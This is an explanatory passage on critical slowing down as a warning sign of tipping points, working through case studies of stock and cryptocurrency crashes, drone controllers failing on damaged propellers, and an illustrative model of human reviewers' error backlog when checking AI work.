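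Researchers also disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation has weakened at all, so tracking its strength is not a simple alternative. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) argues that it has not. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) find indirect evidence that it has, in satellite data showing the Gulf Stream moving north near Cape Hatteras, North Carolina. In their detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream drifted north and then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. A jump of that size would be much easier to see than a change in autocorrelation, and it is physically linked to the collapse. So far, though, the evidence that the jump comes first is from only one simulated collapse.

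## Financial crises

Unlike the Atlantic circulation, stock markets have crashed many times while people were measuring them. Daily prices for the Dow Jones index of American shares go back more than a century and include long calm periods for comparison. Researchers have looked for slowing before most of the famous crashes and found little.

### Why a crash might be a tipping point

*Explaining What Leads Up to Stock Market Crashes* (2008) argues that markets work well while traders make their own decisions. When information becomes too complex, more traders follow simple rules and copy each other, and a price bubble builds up. The traders become more and more alike until the market reaches a critical point and crashes.

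Another argument starts from borrowed money. If the price falls far enough, an investor who bought with a loan has to sell, which pushes the price down further and forces others to sell. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, describes this with a single number λ, the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling triggers. An initial forced sale of V dollars then leads to a total of

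V + λV + λ²V + … = V/(1 − λ)

Each round of selling is λ times the previous one, so the total is twice the initial sale at λ = 0.5, ten times at 0.9, and unlimited at 1. λ works like the lag-1 autocorrelation of a disturbed system. If it rose gradually towards 1, the market would take longer to settle after each shock.

In a price record, slow recovery would mean that a price takes longer to get back to its usual level after a disturbance. Nobody can observe that level directly, so researchers subtract a smooth curve from the logarithm of the price, as they did with the ancient climate records. They don't use daily returns (the percentage changes in price) because successive returns are almost uncorrelated.

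### The crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, studied all four crashes in the Dow Jones, the last three of these in the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ, and the last two in the main German and British indices. For each crash they took about four years of daily prices, ending at the index's peak in the crash year so that the crash itself could not affect the result. They calculated each signal in a 500-day window and used Kendall's τ to measure its trend over the final 250 days.

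Before every crash, autocorrelation showed at most a weak trend. In the Dow Jones, variance rose strongly before all four crashes. Slow fluctuations grew, but fast ones grew about as much. Slower recovery should mainly strengthen the slow ones. These results held across more than a million combinations of settings.

The team then searched 115 years of the Dow Jones for every strong rise in variability, a check that the studies of ancient climate shifts lacked. They found 16. Five came before the four great crashes, four came before lesser crises such as the panic of 1907 and the oil shock of 1973, and seven were false alarms. This count slightly overstates the signal's success, because one of the two warnings credited to the 1929 crash had ended by May 1927. The signal also began at very different times, about two months before the 1973 oil shock but more than four years before the dot-com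 crash of 2000. An investor who sold when the dot-com signal began would have missed a doubling of the Dow Jones.

### Larger shocks without slower recovery

Guttal and colleagues concluded that these crashes were not critical transitions, which happen because a system has come close to a tipping point. They think random shocks to the market grew large enough to push it out of a state that was still stable.

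The variance formula for a randomly disturbed system, σ²/(1 − α²), shows how this could produce their results. Suppose shocks of size σ arrive daily and the recovery time is 2 days:

| | Size of shocks | Recovery time (days) | Autocorrelation, α | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | σ | 2 | 0.61 | 1.6σ² |
| Larger shocks | 2σ | 2 | 0.61 | 6.3σ² |
| Slower recovery | σ | 11.6 | 0.92 | 6.3σ² |
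| Slower recovery, smaller shocks | σ/2 | 11.6 | 0.92 | 1.6σ² |

Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance, and so does slowing recovery nearly sixfold. Someone looking only at the variance could not tell which had happened. In the last row, recovery has slowed just as much, but the variance is unchanged because the shocks are smaller. Scheffer and colleagues note that markets sometimes become less volatile before an abrupt change.

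Larger shocks can make a crash far more likely without bringing the tipping point any closer. Guttal and colleagues used the model

du = (−h + 3u − u³)dt + σdW

where u represents the stock index, h the outside conditions, and σdW the random shocks. The upper state disappears at h = 2. They kept h at 0, far from that point, and let σ increase. At h = 0 the recovery rate is 6 whatever the size of the shocks. The average wait before chance pushes the market over the crest is proportional to exp(4.5/σ²), at least while the shocks are fairly small, so raising σ from 0.5 to 1 shortens the wait about 700,000-fold.

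Rising variance may therefore signal danger, but it is not evidence that a tipping point is near. The model also does not determine whether the larger shocks come from outside the market or from the traders themselves.

Guttal and colleagues also simulated a standard model of herding, in which optimists and pessimists convert each other. The price sometimes crashed, but across 5,000 simulations neither autocorrelation nor variance rose consistently beforehand. In the version they describe, conversions in both directions happen at the same average rate, so the balance between optimists and pessimists drifts by chance. Imitation can therefore cause crashes without a gradual loss of stability.

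### Four crises, crisis by crisis

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) ran a similar test on shorter records of 200 and 500 trading days, with windows half the length of each record. It used the S&P 500 for Black Monday (19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones lost nearly 22% in a day), Hong Kong's Hang Seng index for the Asian crisis of 1997, and the NASDAQ for the dot-com crash. For 2008 it used the S&P 500 and two measures of financial stress, the TED spread (the gap between a benchmark interbank lending rate and the US Treasury bill rate) and the VIX (the volatility that option prices imply for the next month).

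The table gives τ for each signal and, in brackets, the probability of an upward trend at least that strong arising by chance. Probabilities near 1 therefore go with falling signals.

| Crisis | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday | 0.78 (0.045) | −0.57 (0.84) | 0.39 (0.31) | 0.10 (0.44) |
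| Asian crisis | −0.29 (0.67) | 0.39 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.24) | 0.46 (0.22) |
| Dot-com crash | −0.67 (0.90) | −0.56 (0.83) | 0.50 (0.06) | −0.36 (0.68) |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 (0.87) | −0.56 (0.83) | −0.76 (0.95) | 0.76 (0.05) |
| 2008, TED spread | 0.49 (0.19) | −0.38 (0.70) | −0.86 (0.97) | 0.33 (0.33) |
| 2008, VIX | −0.60 (0.87) | −0.51 (0.83) | −0.74 (0.97) | −0.39 (0.71) |

Before Black Monday, autocorrelation rose significantly over 200 days but fell over 500. Before the Asian crisis, it fell over 200 days and rose over 500, but neither trend was unusual. Before the dot-com crash, it fell over both periods, although variability rose over 200 days and the rise was close to significant. In 2008, the S&P 500 and the VIX showed no slowing. Autocorrelation in the TED spread rose over 200 days, but that could easily be chance.

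Diks and colleagues treat Black Monday as statistical evidence of slowing. The evidence is weak, because 12 independent tests of autocorrelation would produce at least one result this strong about 42% of the time by chance. A third signal, which also captures nonlinear dependence between successive days, at first seemed to rise significantly in the TED spread before 2008 (p = 0.018). The researchers traced this rise to how their software sorted the readings into bins, and when they corrected for it, the signal fell slightly instead.

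The two studies disagree about slowing only for Black Monday, and there the 500-day result matches the finding of Guttal and colleagues. They disagree more about variability. Guttal and colleagues found that it rose strongly before every crash in the Dow Jones, whereas no rise in the table is significant at the 5% level. The length of the record probably explains much of this difference. Guttal and colleagues' 500-day window can detect a build-up over years, but Diks and colleagues expected any warning to develop within months and considered such a window too long. In the S&P 500 before 2008, variability fell over the last 200 days but rose over the last 500. The studies also ended their records on different dates and used different tests of significance. Diks and colleagues say their results neither strongly confirm nor contradict the earlier finding on variability.

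Most later work on stock prices also finds no slowing. *Early warning signals for stock market crashes* (2024) found that variance in the Shanghai index rose before crashes in 2015, 2016 and 2020, but autocorrelation showed no clear trend. *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (Nayar and Islam, 2024) examined falls of 20% in individual S&P 500 shares from 2019 to 2024 and found a weak rise in volatility but no trend in autocorrelation.

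Some researchers defend the warning signals. Tan and Cheong reported slowing in the American housing market before 2008, though Guttal and colleagues question whether that result would hold under different settings. Wen, Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) argue in *How one might miss early warning signals* that the signals are reliable and that the evidence becomes more convincing as researchers test more events. Testing more events would help only if researchers also tested enough calm periods to count the false alarms.

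Even the finding of rising variability is disputed. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), which defends the tipping-point view, describes volatility as often stable or falling before the same four crashes. The conflict is partly about definitions, because Guttal and colleagues measured how far prices strayed from a smooth curve, while volatility usually means the variance of daily returns. They also calculated volatility, which did not rise consistently in the Dow Jones or the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash.

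### Does a share price have an equilibrium?

Diks and colleagues got mostly negative results, and one of the reasons they give is also a reason to doubt the method itself. Economists usually model the logarithm of a share price as close to a random walk, in which each day's change starts from wherever the price stood the day before. A random walk doesn't tend to return to any particular level, so it has no recovery rate that could slow down.

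Smoothing can make prices appear to recover from shocks even when they don't. Subtracting a smooth curve of the kind Diks and colleagues used from a pure random walk leaves deviations with a day-to-day autocorrelation of about 0.8, whatever the size of the daily steps, because the curve follows the price and the gap between them keeps closing. The values measured before Black Monday ran from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so they may reflect the smoothing more than any tendency of the market to recover.

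This weakens the conclusion that crashes came from larger shocks to a stable market, because a random walk with growing steps would also show rising variance and flat autocorrelation. The studies are good reason not to rely on autocorrelation in share prices as a warning, but they cannot show that the markets were far from a tipping point. If there is a relevant equilibrium, it may be in something other than the price, such as how much investors have borrowed.

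### Seven crashes in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency exchanges publish data on borrowing and trading that stock exchanges mostly do not. Traders there use perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date, to bet on the price of bitcoin with borrowed money. When a trader's losses grow too large, the exchange closes the position automatically. On 10 October 2025, after the United States unexpectedly announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours.

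Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, looked for warnings before this crash and six others since 2022, using 39 combinations of settings for each. In five crashes, the autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67–85% of the combinations. In the other two, which followed sudden tariff news in February and October 2025, it rose significantly in only 3% and 10%. This fits the theory, since a market hit by sudden news has no time to slow down first.

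This is the most encouraging recent result for critical slowing down, but the evidence is not strong. The significance test ignores the overlap between successive windows, and Garcia Seuma did not check how often the price's autocorrelation rises in ordinary periods. A third crash, in April 2025, also followed tariff news but did show the rise in autocorrelation. Garcia Seuma presents the division into gradual and sudden crashes as a hypothesis to test on new cases.

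Before the October crash, autocorrelation rose in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in the price. Garcia Seuma then ran the same analysis on the crash of August 2024 and found nearly the opposite, with autocorrelation rising in the price in 28 of 39 combinations and in order flow in only one. The paper calls the October pattern "clean, mechanistically plausible, and wrong". One consistent signal was the variance of the balance between buy and sell orders, which fell before all six crashes with data. Compared with 300 ordinary periods, this was unlikely to be chance. But two of the six falls were within the ordinary range, so the signal could not serve as an alarm for an individual crash.

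The companion paper measured the forced-selling number λ during the October crash, on an exchange that publishes every forced trade. λ was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so the initial forced sales triggered further forced sales totalling 11–25% of their size, far short of a runaway chain. One reason is that the exchange took over 63% of the forced selling itself instead of putting it on the open market. The measurement covers one exchange and one crash, but it shows that a record collapse can happen there without λ coming close to 1.

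### Flickering links between markets

Connections between markets might give more warning of a crisis than single prices do. In *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, Gatfaoui and de Peretti (2019) studied ten European stock markets from 1998 to 2014. After removing the influence of the American market, they linked two markets whenever unexpected movements in one helped predict the other a day later. For each day, they used the previous six months of data to check whether any three markets formed a triangle of links.

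Before some major changes, triangles kept appearing and disappearing. The researchers called this flickering, by analogy with a system that jumps back and forth between two states before settling in one. They set d to 1 on days when triangles appeared or vanished and to 0 on other days, and kept a running score S:

new S = 0.01 × d + 0.99 × old S

This score predicted changes in the market best about 275 trading days ahead, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89. Autocorrelation and variance gave no warning of the 2008 crisis in the same data, but the earlier paper *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?* (Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, 2016) had reported mixed results for them.

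The area of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the period contained only three changes of market phase and the researchers picked the best result from 351 possible lead times. One of the three changes was the start of the financial crisis, and the other two were the ends of slumps. In a later check on the French, British and German markets from 2014 to 2018, the score missed the first two turning points in France and Britain and the first three in Germany. It detected the last two in each country, but these were the end of a decline and the start of a rise.

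Some of the flickering may also come from the test for links. Ten markets have 90 possible one-way links, and a test with a 5% error rate would produce four or five false links on average even if no real ones existed. If the false links were scattered at random, they would form a triangle about a tenth of the time, so triangles would come and go even when the markets were barely connected.

Other measures of market structure have had mixed success. The warning scores in *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025), which combine several networks of financial links, rose gradually around the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis but only spiked irregularly around the COVID-19 crash. In the seven cryptocurrency crashes, correlations between coins jumped at the start of six but rose significantly beforehand in only two. One of those two was the February 2025 crash, triggered by an unrelated tariff announcement.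 The earlier rise in correlations might have shown that the market was vulnerable, but it could not have predicted the announcement.

### Traders who react to the warning

Unlike algae, traders change their behaviour in response to forecasts. If a trusted signal indicates that prices will fall 20% next month, anyone who believes it will sell now, and the crash may come at once instead of a month later. Even if the signal was wrong, the selling may cause a crash and make the signal look accurate. Early selling may also shrink a bubble before it becomes dangerous, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. A signal's past record is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once people act on it.

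Diks and colleagues suggest that such reactions may make warnings harder to find in markets than in nature. But reactions to published warnings cannot explain why slowing was absent before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, because nobody was using autocorrelation to predict crashes then. Traders may still have removed the slowing without knowing the theory. If a share were 5% below its normal level and had a recovery time of 20 trading days, a buyer could expect it to regain half the gap in just under three weeks. Traders who noticed this would buy immediately, which would close the gap sooner. Slow recovery in a price is a chance to make money, so it should last only when traders fail to recognise it or lack the funds to act.

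Publishing a pattern in share returns appears to weaken it considerably without eliminating it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published methods for predicting which shares would do better than others. Returns were 26% lower in periods outside the original studies, a drop that they attribute at most to luck in the original results. After publication, returns were 58% lower. They estimate that the difference, 32 percentage points, came from investors trading on the research. Crash signals could weaken more or less than this, since crashes are too rare for traders to learn quickly whether a signal works.

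Measures of market structure may remain somewhat more reliable. A trader who learns that others have borrowed heavily can sell, but this does not repay the others' loans, so the market is still fragile. A regulator can respond by limiting the borrowing, much as the Michigan researchers stopped fertilising their lake. But once banks and funds know which measure the regulator watches, they have a reason to borrow in ways that the measure does not include. The measure could then improve while the market remained as fragile as before.

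## Drones with damaged propellers

A trader who buys a share because it is recovering slowly inadvertently speeds up the recovery. Some machines have a part designed to speed up recovery. A quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, would soon tumble without constant correction, so an onboard computer measures its motion many times a second and adjusts the speed of each propeller to cancel any error. Engineers call this feedback control, and the program that calculates the corrections is the controller. In human oversight of AI, the reviewers would act as the controller. A Dutch team has been damaging drones to find out whether critical slowing down gives a warning before a controller fails.

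### Why late corrections are dangerous

Someone who turns up the hot tap in a shower and feels no change may turn it further. When the hot water arrives, they turn it back too far. The tap and the person both work, but the delay makes the person overcorrect each time.

A small model shows how this leads to slowing. Let x be the error, and suppose that at each step the controller subtracts a fraction g of the error as it stood one step earlier:

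next x = present x − g × previous x

Without the delay, g = 1 would remove the whole error in one step. The delay instead makes an error of 1 that has lasted two steps go through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and repeat that cycle forever. If g is larger than 1, the swings grow. Engineers call this closed-loop instability because it arises when the machine and controller work together, and the machine alone may not have it.

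Recovery is fastest when g is a quarter. Above that, the swings shrink by a factor of √g per step, so correcting harder makes recovery slower. With a random disturbance of variance σ² at every step, the model gives:

| Strength of correction, g | Recovery time (steps) | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.4σ² | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 4.0σ² | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 13.9σ² | 0.51 |

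This is critical slowing down, although there is no fold and no second state to fall into. Past the threshold, the swings grow until something breaks. Surprisingly, autocorrelation (last column) falls as the threshold approaches, because the error swings back and forth and readings one step apart fall at quite different points of the swing. Autocorrelation rises towards 1 before this kind of failure only if readings are much more frequent than the swings.

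*Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), the first of the team's papers on damaged drones, includes a simulation of a weight on a spring, with a controller that pushes the weight back through a sluggish motor. Solving the equations gives a recovery time of 2.7 seconds at a correction strength of 0.5 and 11.6 seconds at a strength of 3. Above 4.59, the system is unstable. Near that threshold, each swing takes about six seconds, and the readings were 0.1 seconds apart, so autocorrelation rose as expected.

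The paper also gives an example in which the loop stayed stable with either a slight delay in the motor or a sensor that exaggerated certain vibrations, but became unstable with both. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the danger.

### Flying on cut propellers

The main experiment used an autonomous drone weighing about half a kilogram. Van Beers and colleagues cut the tips off one propeller at a time. A damaged propeller produces less thrust and shakes the drone. The accelerometer picks up the shaking and the controller overcorrects, which can cause more shaking. Filters can remove much of the vibration from the signal, but they add delay.

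With about 30% damage to its propellers, the drone consistently lost control. Its rotor speeds swung wildly and it shot upwards, which drone pilots call a flyaway. At 15% it lost control only occasionally, during demanding manoeuvres. The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 without damage, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. The drone hovered, flew in circles, or moved between the corners of an imaginary box, and in some flights a large fan blew on it.

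The flight path gave little warning of failure. In the team's illustrated example, the drone with 10% damage closely followed the path of the undamaged one, while at 15% the same task ended in loss of control. The controller compensated for the damage by changing the rotor speeds as needed to keep the drone on course, so the position showed only the small errors left after correction.

For this reason, the team looked for the warning in the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's effort. They took 500 readings a second, subtracted a moving average of three readings to remove slow trends, and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds. For each flight, they kept the median for each of the four rotors. These medians were higher in flights with damaged propellers than in flights with undamaged ones, and the difference was larger at 15% damage than at 10%.

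### How large the difference was

The researchers measured it with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a rotor's median picked at random from the damaged flights is higher than one picked at random from the undamaged flights, counting ties as half. This is the same quantity as the area under the ROC curve in the honeybee study, so 0.5 again means no difference.

| | 10% damage | 15% damage |
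|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Damage to a front propeller | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Damage to a rear propeller | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Typical rise in autocorrelation, all flights | 0.006 | 0.027 |

At 10% damage, the undamaged drone would have the higher reading about two times in five, which is too often for a single reading to serve as a useful alarm. The result for front propellers could be due to chance (p = 0.064). At 15%, the readings separate fairly well, though the rise is still small compared with the undamaged drone's level of about 0.5.

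The comparison makes the signal look weaker than it was, because it includes all four rotors, although most of the rise was in the damaged one, and leaves out every flight that ended in a crash. But the statistics also treat the four rotors of one flight as independent, which is unlikely because they share the same manoeuvres and wind. If the four were perfectly correlated, the margin of error would double and the overall result at 10% would barely differ from chance, though the result at 15% would still be statistically significant.

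A larger limitation is that these figures measure how well autocorrelation separates damaged drones from undamaged ones, which someone could also do by looking at the propellers. Every flight in the comparison ended safely, so the figures don't measure how well autocorrelation predicts crashes.

### Is it really slower recovery?

By the formula exp(−Δt/T), where Δt is the time between readings and T is the recovery time, an autocorrelation of 0.5 between readings 2 milliseconds apart would mean a recovery time of about 3 milliseconds. A drone can't recover from a push that fast, since the motors alone take 17 milliseconds to make most of a change in speed in the team's later simulations. Subtracting an average over three readings leaves mostly rapid fluctuation, and the autocorrelation describes that fluctuation rather than the drone's recovery.

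Vibration could therefore affect autocorrelation directly. Whatever the recovery rate, a steady vibration of 80 cycles a second gives an autocorrelation of 0.54 at this sampling rate, and one of 60 cycles a second gives 0.73. If a cut propeller only shifted vibration towards lower frequencies, autocorrelation would rise without any loss of stability.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The team also cut the propellers of a second, similar drone, which a person piloted in hover for 120 flights. Its controller relies less on the accelerometer, and it could still hover at 55% damage. Autocorrelation rose with damage in this drone too, but the drone tolerated more damage, as one would expect if the signal tracks stability rather than damage alone. The second drone also differed in weight, motors and flying tasks, which weakens the comparison.

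Simulations without vibration are more convincing. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, a follow-up from September, simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They multiplied the force that topples the pole and ran 100 simulations at each setting:

| Toppling force (1 = normal) | Average tilt (degrees) | Autocorrelation of the force on the cart | Poles that fell |
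|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | – | – | 98% |

When the force was doubled from its normal level, the tilt hardly changed but the autocorrelation rose by 0.05. This is the clearest demonstration of compensation hiding a decline, because only the force the controller had to overcome changed. But at 2.5 times the normal force, the tilt had quadrupled and was a more obvious warning than the autocorrelation. The autocorrelation is also sensitive to small differences in set-up. In a second experiment, it was 0.71 instead of 0.74 for the same pole under normal force, apparently because the cart started on target rather than 10 centimetres away.

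### Compared with what?

As with the pasture, a rise in autocorrelation does not show how far away the threshold is, and it means little without earlier readings from the same system. The team acknowledges both limits in its 2025 paper and adds that the signal does not identify the cause of the problem. Assuming that the baseline is healthy is also risky, because a system that was already near instability when the baseline was recorded may fail before the signal changes noticeably.

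The "undamaged" drone used as the baseline for all comparisons in the main experiment had two quirks. Its rear left motor ran 5 °C warmer than the others, which the researchers take as a sign of a fault or damage, and its battery sat towards the back, so the rear rotors had to work harder. The researchers think these quirks explain why damage at the back raised autocorrelation more than damage at the front, and damage on the left somewhat more than on the right. The method deserves credit for revealing the quirks, but a drone with a suspect motor is an awkward choice for a healthy baseline.

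A baseline also has to match the flight conditions. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, compares flights in still air and in wind. Wind raised the autocorrelation about as much as moderate damage did, so at 10% damage it was hard to tell whether wind or damage was responsible. At 15%, the readings were nearly the same with and without wind, because the damage was severe enough to outweigh the effect of the wind.

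The remaining difficulty is choosing what to measure. The researchers recommend the controller's output, or the response of whatever carries out its commands, because instability in the loop is likely to show there. They have no general rule for systems where nobody can record these well or often enough. Their September paper adds that the method is best at detecting rapid instabilities and may miss slow ones that the controller eventually fails to contain. Like other methods based on critical slowing down, it should give no warning of a sudden breakage.

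### Easy flying and hard flying

A monitor would be most useful if it could reveal a weakness during easy flying. In simulations for the September paper, a drone could hover even after one rotor had lost 90% of its thrust, but it lost control in a fast figure of eight every time the loss was 80%. Autocorrelation during the hover rose as the rotor lost thrust, so the danger was detectable before the drone attempted anything difficult.

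Real flights only partly confirmed this. Van Beers and colleagues cut one propeller enough to remove 14.6% of its thrust, then 21.5%, and flew five hovers and five figures of eight at each level. At 21.5%, autocorrelation was clearly higher in the hover. Three of the five figures of eight ended in a crash, and the other two involved flyaways throughout. At 14.6%, the hover looked no different from an undamaged drone's, and autocorrelation was higher only in the figure of eight, which the drone still flew accurately.

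Average rotor speed might have been a better warning than autocorrelation, though the paper does not compare the two as warnings. The researchers estimated the lost thrust from how much faster the damaged rotor had to spin to keep the drone hovering. Thrust in their simulation is proportional to the square of rotor speed, so a 14.6% loss would require the rotor to spin about 8% faster. Average rotor speed therefore contained a sign of damage in the same hovers where autocorrelation showed none. Like autocorrelation, it measures the controller's effort and needs a baseline from an undamaged drone.

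### Predicting the moment of failure

The 2025 paper looked for a gradual loss of stability. A July 2026 follow-up by van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, tried to predict when a drone would fail, which the 2025 paper did not. It covers four drones and 91 losses of control. In 83 of these, the team deliberately spun the drone at up to 2,000 degrees a second until delays in the motors made it wobble and tip past 90 degrees. The other eight were flyaways, four on a piloted drone outdoors and four on an autonomous one indoors.

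The forecaster compares recent autocorrelation values with those from healthy flight and those expected at loss of control, using several windows of different lengths. A short window fills with abnormal values sooner than a long one, so the order and spacing of the alarms give an estimate of the time left. The forecaster doesn't need data from recorded crashes. For one drone, the researchers assumed that autocorrelation would be between 0.9 and 1 at the moment of failure. With this assumption, the forecaster caught the same 34 losses of control, with the same two false alarms, as a version based on real failures.

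| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms in normal flights | Average timing error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56-gram drone, spun | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 265-gram drone, spun | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 | 0.17 |
| Piloted drone, flyaways | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3.1 |
| Autonomous drone, flyaways | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 | 0.7 |

In the one flight not counted as detected, the alarm went off before the dangerous spin began. The best neural networks from earlier work also raised the alarm too early in at least 6 of the same 49 flights.

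On the 265-gram drone, the forecaster raised the alarm, on average, before the tilt exceeded 40 degrees. A simple tilt alarm could not have done this without also going off in normal aggressive flight, when the same drone routinely tilted by more than 70 degrees. An alarm on the rate of spin might have worked just as well, since the spin caused the trouble, but the paper does not report such a test.

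Flyaways involve no such spin, so detecting all eight is better evidence that the signal is general. However, each drone needed its own healthy flights as a baseline, and the autonomous one also needed different window lengths. The piloted drone had only one flight without a flyaway, which served as both the baseline and the test for false alarms, and it still set off the alarm. The researchers point out that the rotor speeds were oscillating worryingly at the time.

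Timing was much less reliable than detection. The warnings came up to 0.9 seconds ahead, and about 0.44 seconds ahead on average for the smallest drone. That drone's average error was close to zero only because early and late forecasts cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of about half a second, as long as the typical warning. Forecasts of the flyaways were off by more than the longest warning on one drone and by most of it on the other.

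A human pilot has almost no time to react in half a second, but the smallest drone's controller runs 4,000 times a second and could make well over a thousand corrections in that time. Nobody has yet shown that it would make the right corrections. The forecaster does not identify the cause of the instability, and it did not intervene in these tests.

As with the beehives, alarms would be less reliable where failures are rarer. Across the four drones, 5 of the 31 normal flights set off an alarm. If one flight in a hundred lost control and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about one alarm in 17 would precede a real loss of control. The false-alarm rate might be lower in gentler flying, because the normal flights included deliberately violent manoeuvres.

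## A review team with a backlog of errors

A drone's controller corrects its errors many times a second, so they never queue up. People who check AI work are much slower, so uncorrected errors accumulate. A small model of this backlog helps separate two times that are easy to confuse. Error latency is the time from when one error is made until someone corrects it. Recovery time describes the whole system, and here it is how long the backlog takes to return to its usual level after a sudden batch of bad work.

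The model is an illustration made for this reference, not one fitted to a real team:

dS/dt = a + bS − cS/(S + h)

S is the error backlog, including unnoticed errors, and a is the number of new errors per day. The term bS adds the errors that arise because new work builds on faulty work, as when an AI system copies a wrong figure from one report into the next. The last term is the number of errors that reviewers correct each day. They can correct at most c = 100 a day, and they correct half that many when the backlog is h = 50. Reviewers correct fewer errors when the backlog is small because they spend most of their time reading sound work. As the backlog grows, they find errors more easily, until the time needed to fix each one sets the limit.

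A fixed maximum is a simplification, but a reasonable one over a few weeks, because few teams can hire that quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what software practitioners say about code review, quotes one as saying, "Reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount." The maximum also depends on effort, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research finding that it costs more to keep reviewers vigilant as AI errors become rarer.

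### Errors that do not spread

If b = 0, errors do not lead to further errors, and the backlog settles at S = ah/(c − a), where corrections equal new errors.

Latency follows from Little's law, which Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, applies to unfinished software. In a stable system, the average time an item spends inside equals the number of items inside divided by the number that leave per day. Dividing the backlog by the daily corrections gives

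error latency = (S + h)/c

Recovery time depends on how much faster the team works when the backlog grows. A small excess e in the backlog changes at the rate

de/dt = −(ch/(S + h)² − b)e

so the recovery rate is ch/(S + h)² − b. With 90 new errors a day and b = 0, the backlog is 450, latency is 5 days and recovery time is 50 days. With 95, the backlog is 950, latency is 10 days and recovery time is 200 days.

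Both times grow without limit as new errors approach 100 a day. Above 100 the backlog keeps growing, but it starts to shrink as soon as new errors drop below 100 again. Recovery slows even though there is no second stable state, fold or hysteresis. In this version latency is a good guide to recovery, because recovery time in days is always twice the square of latency.

### Errors that lead to more errors

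Now let b = 0.08, so that each uncorrected error produces another about every 12 days. The model then has a stable equilibrium at a small backlog and an unstable one at a larger backlog, and as new errors increase they meet in a fold at

a = (√c − √(bh))² = (10 − 2)² = 64

| New errors a day | Usual backlog | Error latency (days) | Recovery time (days) | Sudden extra errors that would tip the team |
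|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 450 |
| 60 | 110 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 230 |
| 62 | 132 | 1.8 | 14 | 160 |
| 63 | 150 | 2.0 | 22 | 110 |
| 64 | 200 | 2.5 | infinite | 0 |

As new errors increase from 50 to 62 a day, latency rises by about two-thirds, from 1.1 days to 1.8, while recovery time more than quadruples. At the fold, a typical error still lasts only 2.5 days, half as long as in the stable team that handled 90 new errors a day without feedback. Reviewers at the fold correct 80 errors a day, so a manager who knew their maximum would think the team had a fifth of its capacity to spare.

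Suppose a faulty AI update adds 100 errors to the backlog overnight. A team that normally receives 50 new errors a day clears half of the excess in about 4 days, while a team that receives 62 a day takes about 26. If the update adds 200 errors instead, the first team still recovers, but the second team's backlog passes the unstable equilibrium and grows without limit.

Collapse can begin slowly. At 65 new errors a day, just past the fold, the backlog takes about 100 days to double from 150 to 300, then only about 34 days to double again. During the first 100 days, latency (the backlog divided by daily corrections) rises from 2.0 to 3.5 days, which a manager might attribute to a busy season. Cutting new errors back to 50 a day at that point would still let the team recover, as it would at any backlog below about 514. Once the backlog passes 1,200, even stopping new errors altogether is not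 enough, because the existing ones multiply faster than reviewers can correct them.

### Why latency stays short

Latency depends on the average rate at which reviewers correct each error, while recovery depends on the effect of adding one more error. At 62 new errors a day, reviewers correct about 55% of the backlog daily, so a typical error lasts less than two days. But because reviewers are already busy, one more error in the backlog raises their output by only 0.15 corrections a day, and it also produces 0.08 new errors a day. The difference, 0.07 a day, is the recovery rate. At the fold, reviewers still correct 40% of the backlog daily, but the extra corrections only equal the extra errors, so the recovery rate is zero.

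Latency and recovery time are therefore different quantities, and latency can stay modest right up to collapse. A team with a steady baseline might notice it rising, but no single latency marks the danger point for every team. In the model, latency at the fold is √(h/(bc)). For a team with b = 0.02, the fold would come at 81 new errors a day and a latency of 5 days. For a team with b = 0.18, it would come at 49 a day and a latency of 1.7 days. At a latency of 2.5 days, the first team would have a recovery time of 17 days, and the second would already have collapsed.

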